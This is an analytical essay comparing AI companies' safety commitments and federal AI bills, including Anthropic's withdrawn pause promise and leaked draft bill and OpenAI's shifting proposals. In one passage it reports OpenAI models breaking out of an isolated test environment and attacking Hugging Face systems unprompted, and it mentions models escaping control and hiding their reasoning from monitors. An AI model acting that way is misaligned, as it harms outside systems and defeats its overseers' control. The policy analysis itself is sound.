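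Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. A commenter on that piece called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments.

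Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, so the change followed its own rules. But it had presented the pause as the policy's most notable feature, and a promise that the company can withdraw when competition gets harder gives the public little protection.

The American distillers' ban on broadcast advertising also ended because competitors had never joined it. But the distillers kept their ban for decades, while Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Breaches of the ban were also easier to spot, since anyone could see a whisky commercial, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic can argue, as no distiller could, that keeping its promise might make the public less safe. It also announced the change and published its reasons, while Seagram had planned to abandon the broadcast ban without saying so.

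After the distillers gave up their voluntary ban on television advertising, the national networks kept refusing liquor ads. An AI company mostly decides for itself when to release a model, so if it dropped a commitment to pause, a law may be the only thing that could restrain it as the networks restrained the distillers.

### The framework and the eight tests

The table applies the tests to the framework as it stood after the February change.

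| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Additionality | Partly passes | State laws already require frameworks and reports on new models, but not a public roadmap or regular reports on overall risk |
| 2. Cost | Weaker than before | The promise that could have cost most now applies only in two situations |
| 3. Target | Mixed | The reports have a schedule, but the roadmap's goals are not binding and the main threshold is hard to measure |
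| 4. Control | Fails | Anthropic's board can change the policy, and did so often enough to produce nine versions by July 2026 |
| 5. Evaluation | Better than before | Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but current models did not require a review in February |
| 6. Competition | Mixed | Anthropic can publish reports whatever its competitors do, but one careless competitor can cancel the promise to match others' safety |
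| 7. Displacement | Probably passes | Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge every leading developer's safety, probably through regulation |
| 8. Consistency | Mixed | Anthropic explained the change openly, but it reversed the company's 2023 position on competitors |

Anthropic publishes every old version of its policy with a list of changes, which makes the result on control less damning than it looks. It has also reported its own lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late, which it disclosed in 2024. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

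California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, but this may not make Anthropic's voluntary promises enforceable, because the company says it addresses the state's requirements in a separate document. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July still contains the appendix on competitors.

The public record can't show whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Withdrawing the promise also reveals little about the company's sincerity, because a sincere company might withdraw a promise it expected to break, while a strategic one might do so to keep its options open.

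### From the June framework to the October draft

In June 2026, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, its proposals for a federal law. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, pay for at least one qualified independent evaluator and protect their models from theft. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the proposed testing to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, since the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

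The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was meant to turn these ideas into law. A company spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill's terms for stopping a model were much narrower than the June description suggested.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these numbers match California's. But California mainly uses them to determine which risks a company must assess and report, and a threshold that is reasonable for that purpose can be too high for deciding when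 the government may act.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, but the work would take eight months. One judge might call the risk imminent because the group could start today, while another might disagree because the weapon wouldn't be ready for months.

Under the draft bill, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's framework treats both chemical and biological weapons as catastrophic risks, but press accounts of the draft don't list chemical weapons.

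**The court.** The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of catastrophe would hardly ignore that harm, but in a close case the wording would favour the developer.

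Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, as Britain's industry-funded gambling researchers do. The draft also set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

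Anthropic's framework sets a stricter standard for the company's own reviewers than the draft bill does. They should have significant experience, and should not be teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The draft could have applied the same standard to everyone.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to TechSpot, the 72 hours would start when the evaluator completed the assessment. If so, an evaluator who discovered a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would have no duty to report it until the assessment ended.

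The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that requires audits as laws it would preempt. States could still regulate child safety and civil rights, but their legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the law if it became outdated.

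Hashim strongly criticized the draft but thought it handled company security, models that escape control, and AI that automates AI research better than the main bill in Congress did.

### Comparing the draft with the bills in Congress

The main bill at the time was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, which DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes. Both the bill and Anthropic's draft required outside evaluators and overrode the main state laws on advanced AI, but only the FRONTIER Act required evaluators to have a licence.

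By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Congress had two more proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The table's descriptions of these three bills come from *Transformer*'s December article on the strongest AI bills.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what showing | At what point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold, from one of three sources | Before or after release, once the risk is imminent |
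| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | That the model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | When the government identifies the danger |
| MONITOR Act | The same | The developer must obtain approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The same | That the model is dangerous | Possibly during development, since government evaluators would work inside companies; most measures would start after 18 months |

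The most important difference is who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that can't get approval has to wait, so a safe model may reach the public late. Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays available if the government can't prove its case, even if the model is dangerous.

The evidence is likely to be unclear in many cases. In February, Anthropic said it could not make a strong case that its models' biological risks were either low or high. The Commerce Department would know less than Anthropic, yet it would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. This is the best argument against the draft because it relies on the company's own account of how hard these risks are to measure.

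Anthropic's draft compares more favorably on preemption. In October it treated state laws much as the FRONTIER Act did, apart from the extra limit on state legislatures and courts. By December, none of the three bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws, so Anthropic's October draft was further from the other proposals than when it leaked.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June proposals written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He said the draft translated those proposals and did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some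 ideas, such as Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development, were too new to put into legal language.

He conceded the most on preemption. He had told lawmakers the wording was "not precise enough", and he now promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He was also open to revisiting the $1 billion threshold.

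Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to stop a model is substantial and that governments could abuse it, so judges should apply a meaningful standard. Anthropic had faced such power in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models. LawAI did not say whether that decision was wise, but thought it made a federal law on such risks "an urgent necessity".

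It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented a repeat. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but it barred other agencies from suspending a model. Lawyers could disagree about how to reconcile the two.

Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse such a power but, unlike Cimino, thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be impossible to undo. A bill could address both concerns by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model for, say, ten days, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. The company would lose at most ten days' sales to a mistaken or spiteful order, and the government could stop a dangerous model without waiting for a hearing.

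Anthropic's public position soon moved well beyond the draft. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace of development. Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. Lifland thought the risks could not become very small without many years of slower development and an agreement with China, and he wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible.

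On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the draft and that it was less than a formal bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He acknowledged mistakes, said the team had gone beyond its intended task, and admitted that he had not read the text. His account agrees with Cimino's about where the request came from. It is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

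### The draft bill and the eight tests

These results are for the text that Politico published, without the changes Anthropic promised.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Additionality | Partly passes | It would add federal duties on security, but Illinois already requires audits from 2028 |
| 2. Cost | Unclear | Anthropic would face audits, but would gain protection from state laws and some government orders |
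| 3. Target | Mixed | The threshold has numbers, but "imminent" is open to dispute |
| 4. Control | Mixed | Companies could not rewrite the law, but the regulator could not update it either |
| 5. Evaluation | Fails | Companies could choose and pay evaluators who had certified themselves |
| 6. Competition | Passes | It would bind competitors as well as Anthropic |
| 7. Displacement | Fails | It would override state laws and offered Congress a weaker alternative to the FRONTIER Act |
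| 8. Consistency | Mostly fails | It conflicted with several of Anthropic's public positions |

It matters that the draft bill passes the test on competition, because competition was the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment. A law that places modest duties on every leading developer could do more good than a strict promise from one developer. That advantage would be smaller if the law also removed stricter state rules. The FRONTIER Act would also have bound competitors.

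The timing made the draft more harmful on displacement, because legislators were considering much stricter ideas that autumn. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models. A draft from a company known for its concern about safety could make a weaker law seem sufficient. There is no evidence so far that the draft persuaded anyone to drop a stronger bill, and by December the bills in Congress had become stronger on state laws.

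The draft bill contradicts Anthropic's earlier positions most clearly on preemption. In June, the company opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft would have overridden state laws with a weaker federal one. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it had also written that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed, but the draft did not give the Commerce Department that power.

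A report about Anthropic's lobbying suggests the same thing but is weaker evidence. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl story, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models. But according to the same story, it also pushed to make companies disclose their risks to the public, which would have made the bill stronger in that respect.

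Critics inferred different motives from this. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first, and Hashim thought it was trying to protect itself from a hostile government. Cimino's account of a rough first translation is also possible, as is some mixture of the three. The emails between Anthropic and the congressional offices might show what the offices had asked for, but they are not public.

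Legislators can fix the draft without knowing Anthropic's motive. They could license the evaluators, let the Commerce Department update the rules, allow short suspensions before a hearing and leave stronger state laws in place. If Anthropic supported those changes in writing, including the ones that would make it easier to stop its own models, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than either explanation of the draft.

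## What OpenAI and other AI companies have asked governments for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has been telling governments how to regulate AI since at least 2022. At different times it has asked for government licences, a voluntary arrangement and binding national rules. It has been far more consistent in preferring national rules to state ones.

### OpenAI's requests from 2022 to 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The hearing was the first of six on AI oversight, which together had 21 witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) notes that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

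A month later, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in the European Union's AI Act. The company had argued in a paper it sent to officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties.

The paper and the testimony conflict less than they appear to. Altman wanted licences for models above some level of ability, and GPT-3 was a weak model by 2023. There is also a case for regulating uses rather than models, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported the separate category of duties for general-purpose models that the European Parliament had added to its text. But the public learned what OpenAI had asked for only because *TIME* obtained the documents through freedom of information requests.

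By March 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking for licences. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781. This was policy substitution, because OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in place of state rules. Dean Ball, who published his plan for private certifiers the same year, told *The Verge* that the request for preemption "confuses me a little bit". OpenAI had proposed hardly any federal rules to replace the state ones. That May, according to *The Washington Post*, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

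OpenAI's record on individual measures is more mixed:

| Measure | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| California's AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content (2024) | Supported |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept companies that had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement |
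| Illinois's SB 3444, on liability (2026) | Supported |
| Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits (2026) | Supported |
| The FRONTIER Act's independent audits (2026) | Supported, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* |

The Illinois liability bill is the hardest of these to defend. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that it would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters, such as those killing 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ball's plan would require developers to satisfy an outside certifier before they got such protection, whereas a careless company could have gotten much of it under the Illinois bill by publishing its own report.

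### The 2026 proposals

In early June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, which it summarised in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Under the plan, Congress would build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, developers would commission annual independent audits and report serious incidents.

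The blueprint still asked for federal law to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI wanted a federal law similar to the one in Illinois, which would have kept the audits. But a state that discovered a new danger could no longer have passed a stricter law.

In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard before Congress acts by passing laws that match one another (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He said these laws should include incident reports, independent audits, and published safety frameworks with risk assessments. He warned of "policy creep" beyond these elements and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

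Some of this is sensible. Few states could hire enough people to test whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, and much of the relevant information is classified. The argument about expertise applies to testing, but it is a weaker reason to stop states from setting higher penalties or stricter rules for auditors.

Lehane also praised the federal discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as "a productive step forward". The draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and licensed the auditors. Licensing would have partly fixed a weakness in OpenAI's blueprint, under which developers hire their own auditors.

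In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists common testing protocols, independent assessments, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which a model would have to pass before release. *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) described this as a reversal. The request did reverse Altman's 2025 objection to government approval, but it was a smaller step from OpenAI's position in July, when Lehane wrote that companies should meet "clear requirements", including audits and strong security.

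OpenAI may have changed its position because of new evidence. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI cites the incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

Another explanation is political. Just before the November midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI was planning a policy push and that AI companies would face harsher treatment in Washington. Ofcom found in Britain that companies often propose rules when they expect someone else to write stricter ones. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so a legislator can't tell from the September request which is right.

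### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google made a similar request in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, asking for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules, especially on the development of frontier models. Google also objected to disclosure rules it considered too broad. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

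The companies' positions on testing are easiest to compare in Europe, where the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 for companies covered by the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to test them for severe risks and get outside evaluations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to obey the Act, so its refusal is better evidence of its view of the code than of whether it tested its models.

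| Company | State laws | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress to override them in 2025 and 2026 | Preferred voluntary cooperation in 2025, asked for mandatory tests in 2026 |
| Google | Asked Congress to override rules on frontier models in 2025 | Signed the EU code but opposed broad disclosure rules |
| Meta | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban in 2025 | Refused to sign the EU code |
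| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year ban in 2025, but its 2026 draft bill would have overridden several state laws | Signed the EU code and proposed mandatory testing in 2026 |

By July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had published a paper on international standards, which Lehane welcomed. But company leaders' essays are a poor guide to what their companies' lobbyists ask for, as Anthropic's draft bill showed.

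### Company money and personal money

AI companies, their executives and their investors have also paid for election campaigns. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million in commitments at its launch in August 2025 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman personally, and others |
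| Meta's political committees | About $65 million, as *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 | Meta |
| Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Groups supporting Donald Trump in 2024 | About $250 million | Elon Musk personally |

Meta's committees are separate from Leading the Future, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly gave the same amount. The paper instead says that all four companies gave the money to Trump's campaign.

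A company's board is responsible for what the company spends but has much less say over how an executive spends his own money, so it would be wrong to treat Brockman's donations as OpenAI's policy. They are still relevant to how much trust his own proposals deserve. Leading the Future campaigns for national rules in place of state ones, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave money to a group on the other side, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is also corporate political spending, and a legislator who benefits from it has the same reason to be careful.

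### Two attempts to measure influence

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how AI companies influence policy. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The articles came from two sources. The researchers took 75 from Reuters coverage around four policy events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They drew the other 25 at random from a collection that they had put together themselves. (Birhane and colleagues' online summary attributes all 100 to the four events.) The two groups gave quite different results:

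| | Researchers' own collection (25) | Reuters sample (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary coverage, though even that sample includes only articles about AI regulation. Reporters also can't write about private meetings they never hear of, so the 3% for lobbying is a poor measure of how much lobbying takes place.

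Two people labelled each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Labels such as "playing victim" and "misinterpret laws" require a judgement about whether the company is right, so some disagreement was inevitable. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether any of these tactics changed a law. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of news reports is not enough to establish that.

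The second study looked at what companies write to regulators. When an American agency plans a rule or wants information, it opens a public file called a docket, and anyone can comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 dockets about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and adjusted for length. Their results imply these numbers for a comment of typical length:

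| Commenter | Expected number of citations |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade body or coalition | 6.7 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with large amounts of technical material. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, and 38 organisations, including universities and campaign groups, made 55% of the self-citations.

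The result resembles that of the Scottish alcohol consultation, where about half of the industry's submissions gave no references. But citations are an imperfect measure of information, because an AI developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model without citing anything, and regulators lack this knowledge most. "Business" here also covers every kind of company, so the average may not describe OpenAI or Google well.

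The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and it did not measure what agencies did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The two studies are compatible, because a company could send a regulator a comment that cites little evidence and still persuade a minister in a private meeting. Neither study can show how much influence AI companies have. To find out, researchers would need to compare drafts of a rule from before and after companies commented, and know who met the officials in between.

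### Do demands for evidence delay rules?

Tran and colleagues think businesses' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, because businesses cite so little evidence themselves. Their data can't show this, but Stephen Casper and two colleagues make the argument more fully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They say the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and the earlier successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. Legislators who wait for proof that a rare disaster can happen may not get it until the disaster happens.

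Several people on the other side have no obvious financial reason to want delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Without some standard of evidence, a legislator could justify almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough outcome. The investor Martin Casado, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, does have a financial stake, wants new rules to wait until researchers know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

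Supporters of evidence-based policy have also responded to the criticism that it causes delay. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise called for strong evidence only before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help produce evidence, for example through testing before release, more disclosure and protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues want much the same, and list 15 goals for rules that would reveal more about AI's risks.

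The disagreement is therefore about rules that stop or delay a model while the evidence is incomplete. For those rules, the harm a mistake would do matters as much as the amount of evidence. An unnecessary short delay is much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download. A permanent ban needs a stronger case than a short delay does.

A legislator can also check whether a company that asks for more evidence supports the rules that would produce it. A company that calls the risks speculative but opposes incident reporting is helping to hide the evidence it asks for. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois counts in its favour on this test.

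Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical work on safety can weaken oversight. In their account, companies can use evaluations and training methods to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls, and some privacy techniques can help a company argue that a data law doesn't apply to it. They describe how this influence could work but don't measure how often it happens. A safety technique can also protect people while serving the company's lobbying, so legislators still have to ask who controls the standard.

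### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

OpenAI's most recent proposal depends heavily on a technical standard. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the two wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control.

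The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model. To decide when a check is due, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the words that came next probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

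*perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)*

Suppose a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity would be the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

Measuring perplexity takes little compute, gives a precise result, and can reveal progress before a model is released. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. The figures OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) are based on its own code, which competitors can't use to test their models. A shared limit would need a common set of texts that no company had trained on. Perplexity also describes a model after its first stage of training, so it would miss much of what "reasoning" models learn later. This is probably why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

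| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Additionality | Unknown | Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether the limit would stop anything OpenAI planned to do |
| 2. Cost | Potentially high | OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a competitive cost, but a loose limit would cost little |
| 3. Target | Fails so far | The proposal has a possible measure but no first threshold and no standard for passing the monitoring check |
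| 4. Control | Fails so far | It does not settle who could change the limits or order a pause |
| 5. Evaluation | Fails so far | It names nobody to review the companies' evidence |
| 6. Competition | Mixed | The limits are meant for every leading developer, but nothing happens to one that refuses |
| 7. Displacement | Unclear | OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, but an agreement among companies could make a law seem unnecessary |
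| 8. Consistency | Mixed | OpenAI has moved from licences to voluntary cooperation and back to binding rules in under four years |

It would be unfair to treat all these failures as final, since OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) usefully distinguishes deciding when a model needs a check from deciding whether it has passed. Perplexity could help with the first decision, but reviewers would need a separate test for the second, such as whether monitors catch a model that researchers have trained to hide what it is doing.

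Legislators could act without the companies' agreement. They could have CAISI choose the texts, set the first threshold and appoint the reviewers, and then apply the same limit to every developer. OpenAI has already asked for mandatory tests and a stronger CAISI, so it would struggle to object to the principle. Its response to a specific number would be much more informative than its support for limits in general.
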